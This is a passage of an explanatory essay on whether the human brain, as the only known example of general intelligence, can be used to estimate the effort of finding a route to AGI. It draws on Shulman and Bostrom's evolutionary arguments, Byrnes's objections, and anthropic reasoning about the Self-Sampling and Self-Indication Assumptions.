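# Can the search for a route to AGI be estimated from one known example?

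## The question and what one known example can show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. To estimate how long the search for it will take, forecasters would normally look at how much time and effort earlier successes took. The only undisputed success is the human mind, which evolution produced over hundreds of millions of years without engineers or a goal. Philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have debated whether that single case is evidence of how much time and effort an engineering project would take.

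In the conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, calls the human brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" for general intelligence. An existence proof is a known case that shows something is possible, but not how hard it is to achieve. The phrase comes from mathematics, where one can sometimes prove that an equation has a solution without having a method for finding it.

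A route to AGI is a combination of architecture, training method, data and computation that would yield AGI if someone carried it through. A search is any process that tries designs and keeps what works, including evolution, human research and a program that tests designs automatically. Search effort is the amount of time, researcher time or computation needed to find a route. It excludes the resources needed to run the design afterwards, and the two can differ greatly. For example, a pill that costs a few cents to make may have cost a billion dollars to discover.

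Forecasters define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers then checked, lists eight definitions in use. The choice of definition greatly affects the forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the report, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Hassabis wants a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He suggests a test that very few humans would pass, which is to train a system on nothing later than 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

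### Units of computation

Many estimates measure the effort of a search in units of computation. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP counts total operations and FLOP/s counts operations per second, so multiplying FLOP/s by a number of seconds gives a total in FLOP.

The supercomputer Frontier is a convenient yardstick. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, written when Frontier was the world's fastest machine, gives its speed as 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s, where 10^18 is a one followed by eighteen zeros. At that speed, Frontier performs about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a day and about 5.3 × 10^25 in a year. The year's total is roughly two and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the day's.

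Writers often mix these units up, so a reader has to check which one is meant. "FLOPS" usually means the rate, but some writers use it as the plural of FLOP. Sarma and colleagues describe thresholds for training computation in "floating-point operations per second", although training computation is a total number of operations.

### Four meanings of "estimate"

Someone who offers to estimate the search for AGI may be answering any of these questions:

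- Is AGI possible at all? The answer is yes or no, or a probability.
- How much computation would be enough? The answer is an upper bound in FLOP. Some procedure would succeed with that much, and a better one might need far less.
- How much research would it take to find a route? The answer is in researcher-years, and it has to cover the failed ideas along with the one that works.
- When will it happen? The answer is a date, or a spread of probability over dates.

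Suppose someone proved that a crude search, which any competent programmer could set up today, would reach AGI after 10^30 FLOP (a made-up figure). AGI would then certainly be possible, but its date would still be unknown. The Frontier supercomputer would need nearly 19,000 years to finish the search, while a machine a million times faster would need a week, so the date would depend on when somebody built such a machine and agreed to pay for the run. The proof also wouldn't establish how much research it would take to find a route that needs less computation. It would be consistent with ten people finding one next year that needs a thousandth as much, or with ten thousand people looking for decades and finding nothing better than the crude search.

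Real forecasts have the same gap. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It estimates when various very large training runs, with sizes taken from biology, will become affordable. Holden Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) defends the report while granting most of the criticisms he had heard of it. The report projects that by 2100 people will be able to afford as many computations as all the animals in history performed. Even so, Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI by then at only about two in three.

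He is cautious partly because computing power is probably not the only obstacle. Developers also need training data and a way for a system to practice a hard task a huge number of times, and providing that practice may be prohibitively difficult. A breakthrough could also bring transformative AI long before the largest runs become affordable. So he uses the computation estimate to judge which dates would surprise him, not to predict a particular year.

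Forecasts of a date are also weak because nobody can check the forecasters' record on this question. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI would be a one-time event and has not yet occurred. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

### What a single case supports

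The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, because it is a counterexample to any argument that no physical system could have it. Concluding that a computer could also have it requires another premise, that a computer can carry out whatever the brain does that matters for intelligence. Hassabis accepts this premise. He describes the brain as a biological approximation to a Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's abstract model of a general-purpose computer. The premise is widely held, but the existence of brains does not prove it.

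The brain also shows that a certain size and power supply are enough for general intelligence. An adult brain has a mass of about 1,350 grams and uses about 400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* also gives 20 watts, for 86 billion neurons. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives 15 watts, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 12. These estimates are all within a factor of two of each other. The supercomputer Frontier draws 21 megawatts, about a million times the 20-watt estimate.

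The brain's 20 watts can't be taken as a power budget for computer chips, because neurons and transistors work differently. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues from energy use that present-day semiconductor technology cannot support an artificial superintelligence, though it does not rule one out in principle. Superintelligence is well beyond AGI, so the argument does not apply directly to AGI, but it does show why a power budget that is enough in one material may not be enough in another.

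Converting the brain's activity into FLOP/s is harder than measuring its power. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a figure of at least 10^17 FLOP/s, by one definition of an operation at a synapse (the junction between two neurons), but warns against taking the comparison with digital computers literally. The energy paper raises the concern that any such conversion may be a mismeasurement. If 10^17 is about right, the Frontier supercomputer runs about seventeen times faster than a brain, yet nobody thinks it is an AGI, because it lacks a route to becoming one. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that computation is necessary for capability but not sufficient.

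The power budget covers the energy needed to run a brain, and here that is especially easy to confuse with the resources needed to find its design. Running a brain at a steady 20 watts for twenty years takes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which Frontier uses in ten minutes. That is very little energy for an educated adult brain. But every such brain grew from a genome that evolution had already found, and the 3,500 kilowatt-hours exclude the energy used in that search.

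Engineers can also try to copy a single working example. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, which has promoted this strategy since 2015, holds that following the brain's architecture can narrow the range of designs engineers need to consider, as *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) explains. If that works, the example directly reduces the amount of searching needed. The size of the reduction depends on how well researchers understand the brain, and they do not yet have a clear account of at least the mechanisms behind its efficiency.

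### What it leaves open

If a stranger shows you a winning lottery ticket and you know nothing else about the lottery, you can be sure that winning tickets exist. You can also check the ticket's thickness and price. But you can't tell how many tickets the lottery sold, because the winning ticket would look the same whether it sold a hundred or a hundred million.

That missing number determines how many tickets someone who now wants to win should expect to buy. If each ticket independently wins with probability p, a person who buys them one at a time will need 1/p tickets on average. That is a hundred tickets if p is one in a hundred, and a hundred million if p is one in a hundred million. In the search for AGI, p corresponds to the share of workable designs among those the search would try. Seeing one workable design without the failures leaves that share almost entirely unknown.

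The lottery comparison is too simple in one respect. A losing ticket gives the buyer no information about which ticket to buy next, whereas evolution built on partial successes and engineers learn from near misses. A search like that can take far fewer than 1/p blind tries. How many fewer depends on how the workable designs are distributed among the unworkable ones, which we can't learn from a single success either. Humans could also only have found themselves in a world where the search had succeeded (an observation selection effect), so our existence is weaker evidence of good odds than it first appears.

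A single case also doesn't show what is typical. One measurement can't be used to estimate how widely others would vary, because the standard formula for a sample's variance divides by n − 1, which is zero when n is one. The brain has to grow from a single cell and run on food, but other designs for general intelligence may not have to do either. Most workable designs might be much larger than a brain, or much simpler. Since the brain runs on 20 watts, the most efficient design that physics allows needs at most 20 watts. But the first design engineers find could use far more power and still count as AGI.

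AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades. Hassabis describes that number as just about enough for the system to pick up the regularities. Anyone trying to learn the regularities of generally intelligent systems has one example, the human brain, plus the brains of animals that share much of its ancestry.

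### Where further evidence might come from

A second example would help greatly, and researchers disagree about how close one is. Hassabis expects AGI around 2030 and is increasingly confident that the industry has found the right technical path, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). But he told Manyika that it is "an open empirical question" whether larger versions of present models will be enough. According to Sarma and colleagues, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks the current kind of language model cannot reach human-level intelligence because it lacks a model of the world and cannot plan.

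Without an agreed second example, forecasters have turned to two other bodies of evidence. One is the history of evolution, which shows how long the steps toward intelligence took and which abilities arose more than once in separate lineages. It also allows rough guesses at how much computation nervous systems performed. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) use this record to examine an argument made by several earlier authors that, since blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do so in the not-too-distant future.

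The other is the record of hard engineering and research problems, such as powered flight, nuclear fusion and famous unproved conjectures. Unlike the lottery ticket, this record includes failures and unfinished attempts as well as successes. It is also measured in researcher-years and dates, the units needed for the last two meanings of "estimate", whereas evolution's history bears mostly on computation. Sarma and colleagues doubt that historical analogies are much use for something as unprecedented as AGI.

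Each kind of evidence needs a premise to connect it to AGI. Reasoning from past research problems requires assuming that AGI is comparable to the problems chosen, and it is easy to choose ones that give the answer one already favors. Reasoning from evolution requires assuming that what evolution found is not extremely hard for engineers to find.

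## From "evolution did it" to "engineers can do it"

The assumption that engineers can find what evolution found goes back at least to 1976, when the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that evolution had produced several examples of intelligence under tight constraints. He argued that this should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". Shulman and Bostrom quote both Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, who later stated the argument more formally.

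Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, builds it from two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters". By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. "Before long" means within centuries, though in 2010 he guessed that the chance of human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat over one half. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI. The qualification doesn't make the conclusion trivial, because the problem turning out to be too hard wouldn't count as a defeater. In that case people would lack the ability.

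The case for the second premise is that evolution works without intelligence or forethought. If a process like that can produce human minds, people who can think ahead should in principle be able to do it much faster.

Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument. Perhaps evolution had supernatural help, followed a history too complicated for anyone to repeat, or needed an enormous amount of luck. To deal with these, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, and he means them to exclude extraordinary luck too. This makes the second premise easier to accept but the first one harder. The first premise now goes beyond the ordinary biological claim that evolution produced human intelligence. It also claims that this took no extraordinary luck, and nobody has measured the odds.

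Chalmers also gives an argument that doesn't depend on whether evolution was lucky. The brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would be AI. The argument starts from the design evolution ended up with, so it doesn't matter how hard that design was to find. But it requires neuroscientists to understand and copy the brain in enough detail, and he thought most of them would find the popular timetables for that too optimistic.

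### Two versions of the argument

Chalmers's second premise leaves open how people would build AGI. They might invent their own methods or run something like evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom treat these as separate arguments because they need different evidence.

They name the first the argument from problem difficulty. In slightly simplified wording, it runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
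2. If so, producing human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is not hard for evolutionary processes, then producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. "Not hard" here means that evolution would produce intelligence fairly reliably on planets with life, and that its appearance on Earth was not just luck.

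The second is the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It keeps the first two premises and replaces the others with a claim about computers. The claim is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence. They would do this with genetic algorithms, which make many varied copies of a candidate design, test them, and breed the next generation from the best. The conclusion is that people will be able to produce human-level intelligence by running such programs.

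The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends little on engineers' inventiveness. They would have to set up the simulated environment and the tests, but the program would find the design. The argument depends instead on computing power, so it leads to an upper bound in FLOP. The argument from problem difficulty leads to a rough date. It doesn't depend on any particular amount of computation, but it does depend on engineers being good at solving this kind of problem.

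Shulman and Bostrom found that a straightforward rerun of evolution would need far more computing power than would be available even after another century of hardware progress at the rate they were used to. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore depends on finding a way to run the search with much less computing power. They write that without an estimate of how much less, we have to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty. Both arguments fail if evolution needed extraordinary luck, since a faithful rerun might then have to cover a vast number of planets before one of them succeeded.

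### Evolution's handicaps

Even if evolution found intelligence fairly reliably, we would still need a reason to think the problem is manageable for engineers. The usual reason is that evolution was a very poor designer, and Shulman and Bostrom explain why.

Natural selection favors traits that help organisms leave descendants, and intelligence often doesn't. Greater intelligence can require more energy or a longer childhood, and these drawbacks may outweigh the benefits of cleverer behavior. In a very dangerous environment, an animal that learns well may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Weak selection for intelligence also slows later progress, because a helpful mutation takes longer to spread, which delays any mutation that builds on it.

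Much of the selection in evolution acted on traits other than intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for example, continually evolve against each other, and little of that has to do with thinking. Evolution also had to produce the molecules that supply cells with energy, which may have taken a large share of all the selection in Earth's history. Engineers can skip that step because they can run computers on electricity.

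Evolution also cannot look ahead. A population can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, even if a very different design would be much better. An engineer who notices this can make a large change, or set a series of gradually harder tests so that each small improvement earns a reward. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it doesn't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

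### Evolution's advantages

However, evolution had resources that engineers lack, including a ready-made, realistic world in which to test designs. A simulated animal needs a simulated world, and if that world had to be accurate down to the particles, the computation would be infeasible. Engineers could avoid simulating the world by testing candidates in robot bodies, but the search would then run in real time, and repeating important evolutionary steps might take millions of years.

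Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism is necessary. They think an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and point out that AI programs often develop in very simple settings, such as games and theorem proving. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment in which general intelligence developed in such a setting.

Evolution also worked on enormous populations. About 10^19 insects are alive today, along with some 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other simple cells. Humans were a small part of this, numbering fewer than ten million before agriculture. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, but selection has still acted on animals with brains for hundreds of millions of years, and on all the members of a generation in parallel.

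Someone who plans to run artificial evolution can at least measure the handicaps and advantages in the same unit, computation. Removing an inefficiency saves computation, while reproducing something that nature supplied requires more. Even so, Shulman and Bostrom could not work out the balance. For all they knew, removing the inefficiencies would save five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude.

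When engineers use their own methods, their effort and evolution's have no common unit. Nobody knows how many generations of insects equal a year of a good researcher's work. The ratio probably also varies from problem to problem, because evolution and engineers are good at different things. Shulman and Bostrom mention in passing how difficult it would be to build robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild, which bacteria and beetles do routinely. So the general rule that anything not hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers looks doubtful. It may still hold for intelligence, but then the reason has to be something about intelligence or about engineers.

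### Why the argument needs outside support

Shulman and Bostrom say that one might accept the step from "evolution did it" to "engineers can do it" out of optimism about human problem solving, or about AI researchers in particular. But they argue that the evidence for that optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, because otherwise the argument assumes what it sets out to prove.

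They also warn that too much optimism about engineers makes the evolutionary argument unnecessary. Someone who is optimistic enough will expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution, so their answer won't depend on what was hard for evolution.

Suppose three people each think it equally likely that intelligence was hard or not hard to evolve. They differ only in how likely they think engineers are to build AGI within fifty years.

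| View of engineers | Chance of AGI if intelligence was not hard to evolve | Chance of AGI if it was hard to evolve | Overall chance at the start | Chance after learning it was not hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very optimistic | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
| In between | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Very pessimistic | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |

The overall chance at the start is the average of the two figures before it. Learning that intelligence was not hard to evolve changes the optimist's and the pessimist's estimates by only 2.5 percentage points each, but changes the estimate of the person in between by 30. The evolutionary argument therefore matters most to people who think engineers can match a process that succeeds reliably but not one that succeeds by a fluke. Both opinions are about engineers, and neither can be derived from the history of life.

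In 2010, Chalmers found the history of AI research discouraging. Every approach had proved surprisingly difficult, and disappointment had repeatedly followed its pioneers' optimistic predictions. Many of those predictions were not obviously unreasonable at the time, so he thought their failure should change our expectations significantly. He still thought that, on balance, the considerations favored AI being possible eventually, and he saw the main obstacle as the search for the right algorithms more than the need for faster machines.

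Shulman and Bostrom grant the last premise of the argument from problem difficulty, that if the problem is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably solve it before too long. That premise also depends on how research goes. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

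Thorstad argues against a different claim, that self-improving AI systems will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he does not discuss the evolutionary argument. He also allows that falling productivity may not greatly hinder research that goes only slightly beyond existing knowledge. So his evidence weakens the step to "before long" only if AGI is still many discoveries away. Even then, a field can keep its pace for a long time if it attracts enough people and money. Chips kept improving for decades despite falling productivity because companies put far more of both into the work.

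### Would engineers let a search do the designing?

Another objection to the argument from evolutionary algorithms is that AI developers don't work that way and have little reason to start. Steven Byrnes (2021) makes this case in detail in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*.

He begins with a program that learns to play Pac-Man using two algorithms. The inner algorithm selects moves based on what is on the screen. The outer algorithm, the learning procedure, keeps adjusting the inner one so that it plays better. The outer algorithm is usually some form of gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the program's internal numbers (its weights), each in a direction that improves the result. Human evolution has a similar structure, with natural selection as the outer algorithm and the way the brain works as the inner one.

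It is tempting to conclude that AGI will arise in the same way. Byrnes says that this analogy has three ingredients:

- **An outer and an inner algorithm.** People write a program that searches automatically for another program.
- **The outer algorithm as lead designer.** The search does most of the real design work, and people may have no idea how the result functions.
- **The inner algorithm as the AGI.** Once the search is over, the program it found can work out hard new problems without any further help from the search. Human brains are like this, since nobody has to wait for natural selection before learning algebra.

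Byrnes thinks AGI could well have two of these ingredients, but he doubts that it will have all three. Much of his argument concerns the second. Developers already use automatic searches to choose the number of layers in a neural network or the size of each learning step. But people wrote the learning algorithm and know how it works, and the search only tunes it. Evolution, by contrast, had to produce the brain's learning algorithm from nothing.

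He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write. A person's learning over a lifetime then corresponds to training the program, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained program. The engineers take the place of evolution.

Byrnes supports this with an argument about which programs are worth finding automatically. A search has to run its candidates a great many times, so it works best when they are cheap to run. It is also most useful when the program is too complicated for people to write. A program that recognizes objects in photographs fits on both counts, because it can process thousands of images a second and has to capture endless detail about how things look. Learning algorithms are the reverse. They can take weeks on a supercomputer, and they rest on fairly simple principles, such as that things seen before are likely to turn up again. (He also appeals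 to precedent: the builders of flying machines did not breed them.)

The time and money each trial takes are especially important if the search copies evolution closely. Every candidate would have to learn about the world from scratch before anyone could score it. Byrnes guesses that this would take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. At one trial a month, ten years would allow only 120 trials. That might be enough to adjust a few settings, but not to invent a learning algorithm that no human had thought of. Developers could test many candidates side by side, as nature does, but they would have to pay for the computation each one used.

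He also expects an automatically discovered algorithm to run slowly. If the algorithm needs a memory but the search can build only with matrix multiplication, the search may build a clumsy memory out of matrix multiplications. A human designer who knew what the algorithm needed would use the chip's own memory.

### The replies to Byrnes

Readers challenged several of these points in the comments. One pointed to research in which automatic searches had found learning algorithms, including a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues. Their search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a program corrects an earlier prediction using a later one. Byrnes answered that the researchers had deliberately included this method among the search's options. He calculated that the search chose among at most 2^104 formulas, so its result contained at most 104 bits of information.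 He guessed that anyone who wanted to use the formula would first have to write thousands of lines of ordinary code around it.

The example supports Byrnes's point about how the design work was divided, even though 2^104 (about 2 × 10^31) possible formulas is a large space for a search that only "tunes". People supplied nearly all of the algorithm, and they could understand the part that the search supplied.

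Another commenter objected to the comparison with flying machines and other inventions, arguing that machine learning already depends on huge automatic searches and that the trained programs had improved enormously while the outer algorithms changed little. Byrnes accepted that precedents from other fields are limited evidence, but said the outer algorithms had changed too. One example he gave was the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

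The longest dispute was about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. A commenter argued that this ability is a learning algorithm, and that an automatic search found it. If so, something like what evolution did had already happened on a small scale.

Byrnes agreed that GPT-3 was learning in some sense, but he thought this kind of learning was quite limited. To master a subject such as linear algebra, a person builds new ideas on other new ideas. He doubted that a model could do this unless it kept changing its weights, which would mean that the outer algorithm was still running. The commenter replied that a model could write what it learned to an external memory and read it back later. They saw the main disagreement as whether a reasonably efficient AGI could work without changing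 its own weights after training. Byrnes had already said that his case was weakest against the possibility of a program that starts with a great deal of knowledge and can extend it without limit by itself, which he thought unlikely but not impossible.

One commenter raised his estimate of the computation the fully automatic approach would need, from 10^28 operations to perhaps 10^33, because progress in getting programs to discover learning algorithms had been slow. He didn't conclude that the approach would never work. The supercomputer Frontier would need about 190 years for 10^28 operations and about 19 million years for 10^33. He also thought Byrnes had exaggerated how slowly the resulting program would run. Since developers can choose a network design that suits their chips, he expected a slowdown of much less than a factor of ten.

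In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope gives another reason why developers would not copy evolution. His topic was whether AI abilities might suddenly leap ahead, but his point about computation also applies here. With a fixed budget of computation, the best method developers know is to train one large model. Dividing the budget among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs, as evolution in effect does, would give worse results. Developers can still use small models to tune the training process before the large run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

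### Which version these objections reach

Byrnes and Pope mostly show that developers will probably choose other methods, which does not refute the argument from evolutionary algorithms. That argument concludes only that people will be able to produce AGI by running genetic algorithms, whether or not they ever do. Byrnes's point about slow trials is a stronger objection. If every candidate needs months of learning before it can be scored, then matching evolution's results on a human timescale will take either far more computers or a much cleverer test.

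The argument from problem difficulty involves no claim about method, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Byrnes even offers some of the outside support the argument needs, because he thinks learning algorithms rest on simple principles that people can work out and program. If he is right, engineers have good prospects however hard intelligence was to evolve, and by Shulman and Bostrom's reasoning the evolutionary argument adds little. If he is wrong, and AGI depends on something people are unlikely to work out for themselves, it matters a great deal whether evolution found it reliably or by luck.

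## Why our own existence says little about how hard intelligence was to evolve

To find out whether evolution produced intelligence reliably or by luck, a biologist would ideally visit many planets with life and count those where an intelligent species evolved. We have studied only one such planet, and intelligence had to have evolved there, because otherwise nobody would be here to study it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when an observation can be made only by those for whom an event has already happened.

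Similar biases occur outside biology. In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg gives the example of Abraham Wald, a statistician who studied damage to military aircraft in the Second World War. Wald advised adding armor where the returning planes had no bullet holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back and so were missing from the sample. Planets where intelligence never evolved are missing from our sample in the same way.

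Sandberg also applies the idea to our ancestry. Every living person has an unbroken line of ancestors going back to the earliest cells, even though 99.9% of all species have gone extinct. We can't conclude from our own unbroken line that lineages usually survive, because anyone able to ask belongs to one that did.

### An easy and a hard scenario

Shulman and Bostrom make the problem precise with two scenarios. In the easy one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the hard one, there is no such path and workable designs are so rare that evolution needs extraordinary luck to find one. Human-level intelligence then evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life.

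In either scenario, the people of every civilization will find that evolution produced their ancestors. They can't tell from that fact alone which scenario they are in, even though the odds of intelligence evolving differ between the two by a factor of 10^1000.

The problem affects only some evolved traits. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with bat sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we probably wouldn't find it on Earth, so we can sensibly conclude that it isn't. The same reasoning about intelligence is suspect, because we would find intelligence on our planet however hard it was to evolve.

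### God's Coin Toss

How much our existence should count as evidence depends on a disputed question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. He puts each person alone in a room, numbering the rooms consecutively from 1. Everyone knows how the experiment works. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

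One answer uses the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your observer class (usually called a "reference class"), here everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only 10 people in 1,000 are. Being in one of those rooms is therefore 100 times as likely under heads, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

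Another answer adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which holds that your existence is a reason to favor hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. Tails would create 100 times as many people as heads, so before you learn your room number you should think tails 100 times as likely. Learning the room number then favors heads by a factor of 100, as before. The two factors cancel, so the probability of heads is one half.

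*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) gives a general version of this calculation. Suppose two hypotheses initially seemed equally likely. For each, let C be the number of people in the observer class and D the number who have exactly your evidence.

- With SSA alone, the weight of each hypothesis is D/C, the chance that a random member of the class would have your evidence.
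- With SSA and SIA together, the weight is C × D/C, which is just D.

A hypothesis's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. In the coin toss, D is 10 either way, while C is 10 for heads and 1,000 for tails. The weights for heads and tails are therefore 1 and 1/100 under SSA alone, but 10 and 10 when SIA is added.

### Applying the assumptions to evolution

A universe with 10^1003 planets with life would contain roughly 10^1003 civilizations in the easy scenario and about a thousand in the hard scenario. Suppose that the observer class consists of all members of evolved civilizations, and that the civilizations are otherwise alike.

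Under SSA alone, considering your own existence doesn't change the odds of the two scenarios. Everyone in the class finds that their ancestors evolved, so D/C is the same in both.

If you also accept SIA, however, you should consider the easy scenario about 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one, because it contains that many times more people with your evidence. Ordinary evidence could hardly outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that all our other evidence made the hard scenario a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy one. Someone who accepted SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence was not that hard to evolve.

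The neutral answer from SSA depends on two conditions. The first is that the universe is large enough for the hard scenario to produce at least one civilization. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so if nothing existed beyond it, a chance of one in 10^1000 per planet would almost certainly have left it without civilizations, and our existence would be excellent evidence against the hard scenario. The observable universe is large enough for a milder version in which one planet in a billion produces a civilization, and human intelligence would still be a fluke in that case.

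The other condition is the choice of observer class. Suppose the class included every animal that has experiences, not just members of civilizations. In the hard scenario, almost all of those animals would live on planets without a civilization, so finding yourself in a civilization would be astonishing. SSA would then favor the easy scenario about as strongly as SIA does. Neal thinks this dependence is a serious fault in SSA, because the choice to include other animals isn't a belief about the world, and he finds it unreasonable for that choice to change such beliefs.

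Even if we accept SIA, we shouldn't conclude that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because we see no sign of other civilizations. If they were common, one of them might have colonized Earth before humans appeared. Someone who accepts SIA can explain this lack of evidence by supposing that travel between stars is impossible, or that civilizations nearly always destroy themselves first. Under SIA, even an initial credence of 0.1% in such explanations would grow to outweigh the hypothesis that civilizations are extremely rare.

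Shulman and Bostrom also consider that advanced civilizations might run enormous numbers of simulated minds. A few civilizations could then use most of the available resources to create observers, so further civilizations would add few more. They conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not nearly as rare as in the hard scenario.

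### The dispute over the Self-Indication Assumption

Many people object to SIA because it supports a strong conclusion about biology with almost no biological evidence. Shulman describes it as "almost an a priori argument", meaning one that hardly depends on observation. Nick Bostrom illustrates the objection with the case of the presumptuous philosopher, which Neal retells. Two theories of the universe fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but the first predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the second about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA would conclude that the first theory is a trillion times as likely as the second. If an experiment then seemed to refute the first theory, the philosopher would blame the experiment, since the chance of fraud or error is much greater than one in a trillion.

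The problem with the self-indication assumption (SIA) is worse when the number of observers could be infinite. If you give any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, then after applying SIA you must be certain that you live in one.

Defenders of SIA reply that rejecting it also has strange results, such as the doomsday argument. You are roughly the 60 billionth human to be born. Under SSA alone, with all humans as the observer class, that is a thousand times more likely if there will only ever be 200 billion humans than if there will be 200 trillion. You should therefore become much more confident that humanity will die out fairly soon, whatever you know about asteroids and wars. SIA cancels this effect, as it did in the coin toss. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that any view other than SIA must accept the doomsday argument,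 along with even stranger conclusions.

Neal proposes dropping both assumptions and using all the evidence you have, which he calls full non-indexical conditioning. You would condition on the fact that someone exists with your exact memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but leave out the information that this someone is you, which is what "non-indexical" means. You wouldn't need to choose an observer class.

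This sounds more neutral than SIA, but it usually gives the same results. Suppose each civilization has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a person with exactly your memories. Such a person is then about a thousand times more likely to exist if there are a thousand civilizations than if there is one. Your memories therefore support a hypothesis in proportion to the number of civilizations it implies.

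The proportion breaks down in a universe so large that it probably contains several people with your exact memories, and Neal advises against relying on thought experiments about universes of that size. Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario needs such a universe, because a smaller one would contain no observers. For less extreme cases, Neal distinguishes theories in which observers are more densely spread from theories in which the universe is bigger. He thinks it is correct to favor more observers when theories differ in density, and he draws no clear conclusion for when they differ in size. How often life leads to intelligence is a matter of density, so his method favors the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, at least until other evidence comes in.

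Philosophers still disagree about whether to accept the self-indication assumption (SIA). Someone who accepts it can grant that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, and then only needs to ask whether engineers can match evolution. Everyone else has to look for facts about the history of life that our existence didn't guarantee we would observe.

### Animals that became intelligent separately

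Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages, provides facts of this kind. For humans to exist, every trait needed for human intelligence had to evolve at least once among our ancestors, but none had to evolve again in another branch of the animal kingdom.

Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, the ability to find objects by sound, which human ancestors did not need. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth is 100 times as likely if it evolves on all of them, so finding it should shift your odds toward that possibility by a factor of 100. The selection effect doesn't interfere, because people would be here to ask the question whether or not echolocation had evolved.

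If complex learning and problem solving also evolved outside our own line, the same reasoning applies to them. Shulman and Bostrom give several examples:

- **Octopuses.** Their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Relative to body size, octopuses now have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles. They can remember, communicate visually and use tools.
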